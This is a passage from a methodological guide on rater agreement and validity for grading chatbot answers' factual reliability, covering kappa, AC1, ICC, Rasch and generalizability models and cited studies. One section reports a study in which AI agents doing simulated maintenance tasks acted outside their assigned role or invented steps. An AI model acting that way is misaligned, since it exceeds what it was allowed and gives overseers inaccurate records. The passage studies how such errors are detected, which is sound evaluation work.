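The drop in kappa from 0.81 to 0.25 is misleading as a description of the raters' skill, but it does reflect a real change shown in the last column. When only 2% of answers are bad, most of the answers that a rater fails are actually fine, so a fail is much weaker evidence of a bad answer than when bad answers are more common. AC1 rises even as that evidence weakens.

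Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that a high percentage of agreement is easier to reach when almost everything passes, so a coefficient should then require more agreement for the same score, but AC1 requires less. They point out that, with two levels, its *E* is the *disagreement* expected from two independent raters with the same totals. In their example, two raters each give 90% positive grades and disagree as much as those totals allow. They still agree on 80% of items, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11. The 90% agreement in the earlier example is also the lowest possible for two raters who each fail five answers.

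Vach and Gerke also reject Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased. Gwet measured bias as distance from a "true" agreement defined by his own model of guessing, so his coefficient came closest, as would be expected. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could be useful in its own right. According to Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, almost all experts consider percent agreement the most flawed measure, but they disagree about how to estimate chance agreement.

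For factual reliability, the low kappa in the first example seems more useful than the AC1, because a scale has to separate bad answers from good ones and the raters didn't agree on a single bad answer. Gwet's model of guessing also fits this task poorly. In that model, raters guess at random, but a rater who doesn't check the claims in a fluent answer will probably pass it. Two raters who passed every answer unread would get an AC1 of 1, while their kappa would be undefined (0 divided by 0).

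But kappa is very unstable when failures are rare. If one of the five answers each rater failed had been the same, kappa would have been 0.16 instead of −0.05, and with three in common it would have been 0.58. So few bad answers provide little information, whichever formula is used, which is another reason to add answers with known errors to the sample. Reporting agreement on the failures separately also helps.

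*Chatbots' Role in Generating Single Best Answer Questions* (Abouzeid, Wassef and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. Seven assessors rated 39 medical exam questions written by chatbots, scoring clarity and several kinds of accuracy from 1 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.066 to 0.116). Yet most of the average ratings were between 3.3 and 3.9, so the assessors clearly shared a favorable opinion of the questions. If they had used only 3s and 4s, an average of 3.7 would mean that 70% of the ratings were 4s, and two people rating at random in those proportions would match 58% of the time.

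Abouzeid and colleagues suggest refining the rating scheme or training the assessors better. That may help, but alpha would also be low if nearly all the questions were good, because the assessors would have little to distinguish. Having them rate some deliberately flawed questions would show which explanation is right. In either case, the ratings cannot be used to identify which of the 39 questions are worse than the others.

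### One rater or the average of many

The ICC divides the variation in grades into three parts: real differences between answers (*V*), differences in how strict the raters are (*S*), and everything else (*e*). For a single rater, it is

ICC = *V* / (*V* + *S* + *e*)

For the average of *m* raters, it is

ICC = *V* / (*V* + (*S* + *e*)/*m*)

Averaging reduces the variation that comes from the raters, so the second figure is higher. Researchers often write the two figures as ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,*m*), where the 2 means that the raters are a sample from a larger group and each of them grades every answer.

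Software calculates agreement from three mean squares, which measure the spread of the answers' averages (MSB), the spread of the raters' averages (MSR) and the remaining variation (MSE). *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a study of dental advice, gives the single-rater formula for *R* raters and *n* answers as (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (*R* − 1)MSE + *R*(MSR − MSE)/*n*].

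The ICC for the average of many raters can be much higher than the ICC for one rater. If the ICC for one rater is 0.70, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the ICC for the average of 27 raters at (27 × 0.70) / (1 + 26 × 0.70), or about 0.98. This higher figure describes how closely their average would match the average of another 27 people. It is of little use to a newsroom that plans to employ only one rater, because the ICC for one rater is still 0.70.

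*Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* contains a more extreme case. In one group, 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265.

Studies of chatbots usually have far fewer raters, and their single-rater figures can be poor. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, the ICC for accuracy was 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the average of three. Even with three raters, half the variation in the average grades came from the raters rather than the answers. *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs* used the Global Quality Score to grade 100 AI-written patient leaflets. It reports an ICC of 0.236 for one rater and 0.481 for the average of three, and withdraws an earlier Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, which had implied that the raters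 almost always agreed.

Neither ICC measures the consistency of final grades that raters reach by discussion or that a senior expert decides. Measuring that would require a second panel to grade the same answers and settle its own disputes.

### Same order or same grades?

Suppose one rater gives four answers a 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a stricter rater gives them a 3, 2, 1 and 0. They put the answers in the same order but never give the same grade. An ICC for consistency is 1 because it leaves out differences in strictness (*S*), while an ICC for absolute agreement includes them and is 0.77.

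*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough if researchers only want to pick out the highest and lowest items, but that they need absolute agreement if they compare ratings with a fixed cutoff. The illustrative scale has fixed cutoffs in its written rules, so it requires absolute agreement. Cronbach's alpha is a poor choice here because it measures only consistency.

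Comparing the two ICCs is still useful. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (*Intraclass correlation*, 2019) advise calculating both, because a higher figure for consistency is a sign that some raters are systematically stricter than others. With "full", "partial" and "none" scored as 2, 1 and 0, the TREC table gives an ICC of 0.53 for consistency and 0.51 for absolute agreement. GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges, but this explains only a small part of their disagreement.

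The 0.51 is also the quadratic weighted kappa. With two raters and a large sample, the ICC and the quadratic weighted kappa are almost the same because both penalize the squared distance between grades, so reporting both adds almost nothing. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, two experts graded 324 chatbot responses with an ICC of 0.828 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.827.

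### How precise is the figure?

A coefficient from a small sample can be far from the value a larger sample would give. A rough standard error for Cohen's kappa is √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*) / (1 − *E*), where *n* is the number of answers, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of kappa. For the 6,742 TREC sentences, the interval runs from 0.32 to 0.35. With only 100 sentences and the same percentages, it would run from 0.19 to 0.48. The interval for the full set is probably too narrow, because many of the sentences shared a topic.

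A more general method is the bootstrap. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the graded answers, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the coefficient. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The dental study did this 5,000 times with 132 answers, keeping each answer's three grades together. Those answers came from four chatbots responding to the same 33 questions. If some questions are harder to grade than others, drawing whole questions, each with its four answers, would be safer. The free software *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) calculates bootstrap intervals for Krippendorff's alpha and accepts missing grades.

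Software can also give the wrong confidence interval. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, warns that researchers widely misuse a standard error for Fleiss' kappa that SPSS, a popular statistics program, has included. Its formula assumes that the raters agree only by chance, so it is suitable only for testing that hypothesis. Gwet simulated 3,500 items and seven raters, and drew 100,000 samples of each size from 10 to 50 items. The 95% intervals from this formula contained the true kappa only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for intervals from his corrected formula.

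### Does a rater agree with their own earlier grades?

To measure how consistent a rater is, the developer has the rater grade the same answers twice and treats the two sets of grades as if they came from two people. In *Clinical scale of artificial intelligence-based nerve segmentation on ultrasound*, seven experts rated every ultrasound sequence twice, and the researchers calculated an ICC for each expert. The method also works for language models. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses Krippendorff's alpha to study how much a model's grades vary when it repeats a task.

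To measure a rater's consistency, the rater has to grade identical answers twice, with a long enough gap to forget the first round. Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, tested advice on back pain that spreads to the leg. They asked each chatbot nine questions, three times each, and two reviewers classified what the responses recommended. Each reviewer's consistency across the three responses had a kappa between 0.70 and 1. But the wording of the responses varied a lot, so a reviewer who gave different grades may have noticed a real difference, and the kappas reflect the chatbots' consistency as well as the reviewers'.

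Having raters grade the same answers twice helps explain why they disagree with each other. If raters often contradict their own earlier grades, they are probably careless or the rules are too vague. If each rater is consistent but they still disagree with each other, they are applying different rules, and statistical models can estimate how strict each rater is.

### Where labels like "substantial" come from

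Many papers translate kappa into words, usually with labels from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch: "poor" for 0 or below, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide.

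The labels don't show how kappa was calculated or how precise it is. Agreement in the TREC table is "fair" without weights and "moderate" with them. Rossettini and colleagues call the agreement between their two reviewers on ChatGPT-4o's advice "moderate", based on a kappa of 0.54 for nine questions. The standard error of 0.23 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99, which covers everything from "slight" to "almost perfect".

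Applying the labels to AC1 is worse, because the two raters who agreed on none of their failures would have "almost perfect" agreement, with an AC1 of 0.89. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should use the labels this way, but that many researchers have done so, following the example of *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet coauthored.

Researchers use several competing sets of labels for the ICC. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows a guideline by Terry Koo and Mae Li that calls an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and anything higher excellent. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning* uses older divisions by Domenic Cicchetti, where fair starts at 0.40, good at 0.60 and excellent at 0.75. An ICC of 0.62 is therefore "moderate" or "good" depending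 on whom the researcher cites. Thresholds can also distract readers from the numbers. The pharmacology study reports that all three parts of its test exceeded the 0.75 needed for good reliability, although its figure for multiple-choice questions was 0.693.

A developer can choose a better threshold by considering the consequences of a wrong grade. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, simulated 4,900 evaluators with known amounts of error to find the level of agreement each amount produced. For the illustrative scale, a developer could decide how many wrong grades the intended use can tolerate, then similarly simulate raters who make that many and calculate their weighted kappa. The simulation has to use a realistic mix of good and bad answers, because the same error rate can produce a kappa of 0.81 or 0.25 depending on the mix.

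### What a report must state

A reader can't interpret a coefficient without knowing how the researchers obtained it. For an ICC, Geijer and colleagues say that results are impossible to understand without the settings. A report on any graded scale should include:

- how many answers the raters graded, how the developer chose them, and how many received each grade;
- how many raters there were, which answers each of them graded, and whether the figures use their independent grades from before any discussion;
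- percent agreement, both exact and within one level, and agreement on the lowest grades separately;
- the name of the coefficient, with its weights for kappa or AC2, or the type of distance for alpha;
- for an ICC, whether all raters graded every answer, whether they stand for a larger group, whether the figure is for one rater or an average, and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement;
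- a 95% confidence interval and the method behind it;
- how the calculation handled refusals, missing grades and answers that raters couldn't settle.

With two raters, the report should also print the full table of one rater's grades against the other's. The table takes up a few lines and lets readers calculate a different coefficient if they prefer one.

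## What makes raters disagree, and can it be corrected?

An agreement coefficient measures how much raters disagree, but not why. The four main causes are carelessness, differences in how strict raters are, unclear descriptions of the scale's levels, and questions on which informed people reasonably differ.

| Cause | Pattern in the grades | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater contradicts their own earlier grades and misses planted errors | Shorter sessions, a rule that raters record their evidence, or a different rater |
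| Differing strictness | One rater grades most answers lower than the others do, but in much the same order | More training, or a statistical correction |
| Unclear level descriptions | Disagreements cluster at one boundary, such as 2 against 3 | A clearer rule, with the disputed answers as examples |
| Reasonable disagreement | Disagreements cluster on certain answers and persist after raters see the same evidence | A rule for borderline cases, or a report of the spread |

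The patterns can overlap. A rater who counts every wrong number as a material error will often give a 2 where others give a 3. This may happen because the level description doesn't explain "material" well enough, even though it looks like strictness. A generally strict rater would also give lower scores at the other boundaries.

A seven-point accuracy scale that OpenAI used for news summaries shows how instructions can lead raters to disagree. The rules, reprinted in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026), describe scores of 1, 4, 5 and 7, but not 2, 3 or 6. Any unsupported statement, however small, limits a summary to 5, and a 7 requires no incorrect statements or misleading implications. It's therefore unclear what a 6 is for, and correcting for raters' strictness wouldn't solve this.

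### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model separates the quality of an answer from the strictness of the person who graded it. It extends a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for tests, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. For a graded scale, the formula is:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *q* − *s* − *t*ₖ

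*P*ₖ is the probability that the rater gives grade *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next grade down. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of the higher grade over the lower one. On the right, *q* is the quality of the answer, *s* is the strictness of the rater, and *t*ₖ is the threshold between the two grades. Better answers raise the odds of the higher grade, while stricter raters and higher thresholds lower them. If raters also grade other properties, such as completeness, the formula subtracts another term for how hard it is to score well on each property.

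Suppose two answers both have a quality of 1, and the four thresholds on the illustrative scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A lenient rater with a strictness of −1 grades one answer, and a strict rater with a strictness of +1 grades the other. For the step from 3 to 4, the lenient rater's result is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. The odds are e^0.5, so a 4 is about 1.65 times as likely as a 3. The strict rater's result is 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.5, so a 4 is only 0.22 times as likely as a 3. Repeating this for the other steps, and making the five probabilities add up to 100%, gives these results (rounded):

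| Rater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0% | 1% | 8% | 35% | 57% | 3.5 |
| Strict | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% | 2.0 |

The most likely grades are a 4 and a 2, although the answers are equally good. If the strict rater graded most of one chatbot's answers, that chatbot would look much worse than it is.

Nobody knows the quality or strictness in advance, so software estimates them by finding the values that best explain all the grades together. This works only if the raters' assignments overlap. If the strict rater grades only chatbot A and the lenient rater only chatbot B, it's impossible to tell from the grades whether A is worse or its rater is stricter. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, with enough shared answers to connect all the raters.

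If every rater grades every answer, the correction can't change the order of the answers, because in a Rasch model the total of an answer's grades contains all the information about its quality. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* gives this property as one reason for the model's special status. The correction is therefore most useful when a large team divides up the work.

The graded response model is an alternative that compares each grade *or higher* with everything below it:

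log(*P*(*k* or higher) / *P*(below *k*)) = *a*(*q* − *s* − *t*ₖ)

One of these comparisons has a clear meaning on the illustrative scale, because a grade of 2 or higher means the direct answer is right. The multiplier *a* can differ between raters. It is low for a rater whose grades barely follow quality, so that rater's grades count for less. Estimating a separate *a* for each rater requires more data.

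### Does the correction change conclusions?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings of the news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, on accuracy (faithfulness to the article), coverage, coherence and overall quality. Pairs of raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.50, partly because so many scores were 7.

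Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be strict. One of the strict raters also stuck to the middle of the scale. The model can represent this habit by setting that rater's thresholds unusually far apart, which makes the highest and lowest scores hard to reach.

Before the correction, T5 had the highest average score of the AI models. After it, two models trained on human feedback took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. Strict raters had graded one of these two models.

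This shows that the choice of raters can affect a comparison, but it isn't strong evidence for the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept. They couldn't estimate a single model for all 19 sources, so they fitted one for each, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. Many summaries also had only one rater. The corrected scores combine all four qualities, so they are weak evidence about accuracy alone.

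The estimates can also help a developer decide which raters need more training. But strictness can drift over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns, so an estimate from the first week may not apply in the last. Mixing some previously graded answers into later batches would reveal such drift.

### Strictness that depends on the subject

The basic Rasch model assumes that a rater is equally strict about everything. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested this assumption for language models. The study concerns hate speech, not factuality, so it shows what the method can detect but not how raters of chatbot answers behave.

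Sachdeva and Boudol used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. Nine language models answered the same questions about 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings, and about a larger set of 5,990. They kept the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how strict each model was.

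The table shows agreement on four of the ten questions for the 70 comments.

| Question | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Average weighted kappa, model against median person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it respectful? | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Does it call for violence? | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Does it call for mass killing? | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Is it hate speech? | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

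The models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten questions. But on whether a comment was hate speech, they matched human judgment least, despite their high agreement with one another. They tended to share a lower threshold for applying the label.

In this study, a strict rater is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less strict than the median person. Their strictness estimates ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. The difference of 1.09 means that, for the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring responses were about three times GPT-5.4's.

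Strictness also depended on which group the comment targeted. In 82 of the 126 combinations of nine models and 14 target groups, the model's strictness differed significantly from what its general strictness predicted. Chance alone would produce about 13 such differences, even at a loose 10% significance threshold. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. Because the scale is based on human ratings, some of these differences could reflect the human raters' own habits.

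A rater of chatbot answers could be strict about medicine, which they know well, and lenient about history. Subtracting one strictness value from all their grades would overcorrect in one subject and undercorrect in the other. The developer can add a term for each combination of rater and subject if each combination has enough grades.

The study also found that high agreement doesn't show that the levels work. On the violence question, alpha was 0.76, but the thresholds for the models were out of order, so at least one response was never the most likely one, however violent the comment. As described earlier, this is the sign of a redundant level.

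### More raters or more questions?

Generalizability theory is a method for dividing the variation in grades among its sources and predicting how much each would shrink with more questions, repeated answers, raters or days. The results depend on what the developer wants to measure. The invented figures below are for comparing the average grades of several chatbots when all of them answer the same questions and the same raters grade them.

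| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between chatbots | 0.10 |
| Different chatbots do well on different questions | 0.60 |
| A chatbot's repeated answers to a question differ | 0.20 |
| Raters differ about which chatbots are better | 0.02 |
| Chatbots change from day to day | 0.01 |
| Everything else that affects a single grade | 0.40 |

General strictness isn't in the table, because a strict rater who grades every chatbot lowers all the averages equally. With *Q* questions, *A* answers to each question per day, *D* days and *R* raters, the error variance of a chatbot's average grade is:

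0.60/*Q* + 0.20/(*QAD*) + 0.02/*R* + 0.01/*D* + 0.40/(*QADR*)

The generalizability coefficient is the variance from real differences between chatbots divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It is close to 1 if another set of questions, raters and days would put the chatbots in nearly the same order.

| Design for each chatbot | Grades needed | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
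| 20 questions, one answer each, one day, two raters | 40 | 0.070 | 0.59 |
| The same, with four raters | 80 | 0.060 | 0.63 |
| The same, with two answers to each question | 80 | 0.060 | 0.63 |
| The same, on two days | 80 | 0.055 | 0.65 |
| The same, with 40 questions | 80 | 0.045 | 0.69 |

For the same amount of grading, adding questions helps most, but only up to a point. With 400 questions and two raters, the coefficient is 0.82. Doubling the questions barely changes it, while doubling the raters raises it to 0.85. The terms for raters and days don't contain *Q*, so adding questions can't reduce them.

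Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated this kind of limit from 350,000 grades by language models. With a single model as the judge, the coefficient for MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions, could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the test had. The limit rose to 0.80 when only the six current models among the nine judges were included. The grades were for general quality, and human raters may disagree more or less than these models did, but the same algebra applies to human raters.

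More questions improve only the averages. The grade for a single answer improves only with more raters, or raters with better evidence.

Repeated ratings under identical conditions can also make grades look more reliable than they are. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated grades from language models for 120 short texts by English learners. When the same model graded the texts again with the same instructions, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94. But the reliability coefficient for a single grade was 0.74 once differences between models and between wordings of the instructions counted as error. Five repeated grades raised it to 0.78, while four grades from two models with two wordings each raised it to 0.88. By the same reasoning, using a second rater usually improves reliability more than having the same person grade twice.

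A small pilot may not estimate the variances precisely enough for such planning. In Kishore's example, the 95% confidence interval for differences in strictness among three models ran from 0.02 to 4.14. The estimates may also not transfer to other groups. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes earlier research in which struggling writers needed more tasks or ratings than other writers for their scores to be acceptably consistent. Weak chatbots might likewise need more questions than strong ones, so the pilot should include both.

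### Should every answer have one true grade?

The corrections so far assume that each answer has a single true quality. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that a rater can reasonably consider more than one grade correct. They call this rating indeterminacy and trace it to missing context and incomplete definitions.

Suppose someone asks what schistosomiasis is, and the answer wrongly adds that the disease doesn't occur in South America. This error may be minor for a student who needs a definition, which would make the answer a 3, but it is material for someone about to swim in a Brazilian lake, which would make the answer a 2. Raters can't tell from the question who is asking, so both grades are defensible.

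If ten raters must each choose one grade, five might choose 3 and five might choose 2, whether all ten considered both grades reasonable or each group rejected the other's grade. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single grades can't be used to determine what raters considered reasonable unless the form has a distinct option for every combination of answers a rater might accept, such as "maybe" for a rater who accepts both yes and no. Otherwise, they recommend asking raters to mark every grade that could reasonably apply.

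Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing a language model as a judge, using nine models and 11 rating tasks, some of them about factual consistency. The judge that agreed best with ordinary single grades performed as much as 31% worse than the one their method chose. But the human data contained only single grades, so they had to simulate which other grades people would have accepted, and the size of the effect depends on the assumptions in that simulation.

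A developer can collect the fuller ratings and still publish a single grade by setting a threshold in advance. This addresses the main objection to fuller ratings, which is that a reader can't do much with "half the raters say 2 and half say 3" and a published comparison of chatbots needs one grade per answer. For example, an answer could get the higher of two grades only if at least 80% of raters consider that grade reasonable. The schistosomiasis answer would then get a 3 if all ten raters accepted both grades, but a 2 if only five accepted a 3. The choice of 80% is a judgment about how cautious the grade should be, so the developer should publish the threshold along with the spread of ratings.

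For most factual errors, though, a spread of grades doesn't mean that several are right. A rater who accepts 1861 as the year of Bilharz's discovery is wrong. Other raters may just be unsure, like the students who scored the false authorship claim, and it would be misleading to publish their scores as a range of reasonable opinion. Guerdan and colleagues mainly discuss subjective properties such as toxicity and helpfulness. On the illustrative scale, indeterminacy is most likely when raters judge what is material or what a sentence implies.

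Stable groups of raters are one sign of reasonable disagreement. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* presents a method for sorting people who rated texts for racism into groups with similar perspectives and scoring each text separately for each group. A group rating chatbot answers could also share a mistake, so raters need to compare their evidence before anyone treats their views as equally sound.

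### Errors that are hard to see

Raters have low agreement on some errors because they have to connect distant parts of a text to find them. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) studied 225 records of AI systems carrying out multi-step simulated industrial maintenance tasks. A language model and a human reviewer independently checked each record for five types of error.

| Type of error | Kappa |
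|---|---|
| Acting outside the assigned role or task | 0.66 |
| Skipping or inventing a required step | 0.61 |
| Contradicting the data | 0.60 |
| Drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow | 0.21 |
| Referring to an earlier result that doesn't exist | 0.18 |

The two lowest figures are for errors that require reasoning across steps, and both rest on few cases. At least one of the two raters reported a faulty conclusion in 27 records, but both did in only four. At least one reported a reference to a nonexistent result in 24 records, and both did in three.

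Badave and colleagues suggest that qualified reviewers may legitimately disagree about these errors. That is possible, but they compared one person with one language model, so the results can't show how often two people would disagree. The human reviewer reported more errors of both types than the model did, which could also be because the model missed many of them.

Chatbot answers can contain similar errors. A rater who checks one sentence at a time could easily miss the contradiction in ChatGPT's answer about the thyroid tumor. Badave and colleagues propose that reviewers trace each reference to the earlier step it depends on. Raters of chatbot answers could likewise record any two statements that conflict, so that a second rater can check the same pair before the developer decides whether the disagreement is reasonable.

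## How can a scale be shown to measure factual reliability?

Raters can agree closely on grades that depend on how polished an answer is. To show that the grades depend on truth instead, a developer has to work out what should happen if they do, and then check whether it happens, using a test that the scale could fail.

### From types of validity to one argument

The method comes from psychology, where researchers try to measure attributes, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association distinguished four types of validity. Predictive validity compares test scores with an outside measure taken later, while concurrent validity uses one taken at the same time. Content validity concerns whether the questions fairly sample the subject. Construct validity, the new type, is for attributes that have no fully adequate outside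 measure.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to establish construct validity, then a new type of validity. Researchers state what they believe about the attribute being measured, derive predictions about the scores, and collect data that could contradict those predictions. For example, a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church should give different results for church members and people who never attend. Finding a difference doesn't prove that the questionnaire measures those attitudes, but finding none would cast serious doubt on it.

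Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected to treating the types of validity as separate and interchangeable, as if a developer could choose the easiest one. He considered them all evidence for a single judgment about what a score means. He also warned that a measure can leave out part of the attribute or pick up something else.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane added a practical procedure. The developer writes down how people will interpret and use the scores, then lists and tests the assumptions behind that use. For the illustrative scale, a stated use might be "An editor may publish answers rated 3 or 4 without checking them again." This assumes that raters notice false claims, can tell minor errors from material ones, and aren't swayed by style. The developer validates the scale for this use, and another use would need its own list of assumptions.

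Theorists still disagree about whether validity should cover both what a score means and how it is used. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the term has come to cover two incompatible questions, whether a score means what its developers say and whether people should use it for some purpose. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the official American testing standards, which treat interpretation and use as one idea. Both sides would presumably want the editor to have evidence that a 3 means "only minor errors" and a reason to think that minor errors are acceptable in print, so they disagree mostly about whether to call the second part validity.

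Developers often provide neither. In the benchmark review by Bean and colleagues, about half the articles offered evidence of validity, and in some of these the evidence was only a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on a similar topic, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles had an average kappa of only 0.52. In psychology, too, the validity of many popular measures is unknown because few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*.

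### Do the levels cover the property?

Evidence about a scale's content comes from subject experts who didn't write the scale. Each expert rates how relevant a rule is to factual reliability, from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). The rule's content validity index is the share of experts who rate it 3 or 4. The table shows invented results for eight experts.

| Rule on the illustrative scale | Experts who chose 3 or 4 | Index |
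|---|---|---|
| 4: all checkable claims are supported | 8 | 1.00 |
| 3: only minor errors | 8 | 1.00 |
| 2: a supporting claim is materially wrong | 7 | 0.88 |
| 1: the direct answer is partly wrong | 7 | 0.88 |
| 0: the direct answer is wrong or invented | 8 | 1.00 |
| An invented source limits the grade to 2 | 5 | 0.63 |

The average is high, at 0.90, but it hides the fact that three of the eight experts rejected the last rule. They may think that an invented source has no bearing on whether the medical claims are true. A common rule of thumb for panels of this size requires an index of at least 0.78 for each item, so at least seven of the eight experts must approve it. If they all decided by tossing a coin, seven or more would approve a rule 3.5% of the time, while six or more would do so 14% of the time.

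The index can't reveal a missing rule. To find gaps, the developer can give the experts a list of known errors and ask which grade each would get. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check of a well-known depression questionnaire against nine diagnostic criteria. The questionnaire covered six criteria well and two partly, and it left out agitation. The 20 error patterns that Martin-Boyle and colleagues collected would be a good list for a chatbot scale.

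Experts may also choose qualities that matter less to users than they expect. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested this with 191 American caregivers, who made 1,146 evaluations of GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections. Before seeing any answers, over 80% of the caregivers rated accuracy and credibility high in importance, and nearly half rated empathy low. The caregivers then rated each answer on eight qualities taken from earlier evaluation forms and on their overall satisfaction.

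Usefulness predicted satisfaction best. One extra point for usefulness, with the other ratings unchanged, multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53. The multiplier was 2.15 for thoroughness, 1.81 for accuracy, 1.75 for readability and style, and 1.48 for empathy. Comprehensiveness, or how many aspects an answer covered, made no clear difference. The most common complaint was that answers were too long.

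The exact order is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for usefulness (1.95 to 3.27) and accuracy (1.38 to 2.36) overlap. Each caregiver also rated all the qualities of an answer together, so a good overall impression could have raised every rating. More importantly, "accuracy" here meant perceived correctness, and the researchers had removed any quality that takes medical expertise to judge. The study is a good reason to measure usefulness on a separate scale, but it does not show which answers are true. A factual reliability scale whose grades closely followed satisfaction would be suspect.

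### What do raters do when they choose a grade?

Two raters can give the same grade for different reasons, and one of the reasons may be bad. Messick suggests asking people to think aloud while they work. For the illustrative scale, a few raters could each talk through 20 answers while an observer notes the reason for each grade.

Raters should first look for evidence about the direct answer. A rater who says "this is well explained, so it's a 4" is grading perceived reliability, even if the answer is true. A rater who lowers a grade because the answer leaves out a treatment is grading completeness, as the physician who marked down ChatGPT's list of antibiotics may have done. The developer might decide in advance that the scale fails if more than one grade in ten rests on something outside the written rules.

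Such observations can change what a score means. Cronbach and Meehl mention a US Navy aptitude test on relative movement that turned out to involve two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. A low score could therefore reflect weakness in either ability.

Raters may be more careful when they think aloud because someone is listening. A log of the web pages they open during ordinary sessions would help show whether they usually check the facts in an answer.

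### Why internal consistency says nothing about truth

Some instruments ask several questions about each answer and add up the scores. Factor analysis can identify a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain why scores on some questions rise and fall together. If questions about truth and questions about tone all belong to one factor, the raters probably didn't separate the two. The illustrative scale produces only one grade, so this analysis doesn't apply to it.

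Researchers choose the names of factors, so they need evidence that the names fit. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a standard factor analysis of language models' scores on difficult tasks produced a dominant factor that resembled a general ability but appeared to be a proxy for model size. Similarly, a factor that a developer calls "accuracy" could reflect answer length.

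Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the items rise and fall together. For *k* items, the formula is:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

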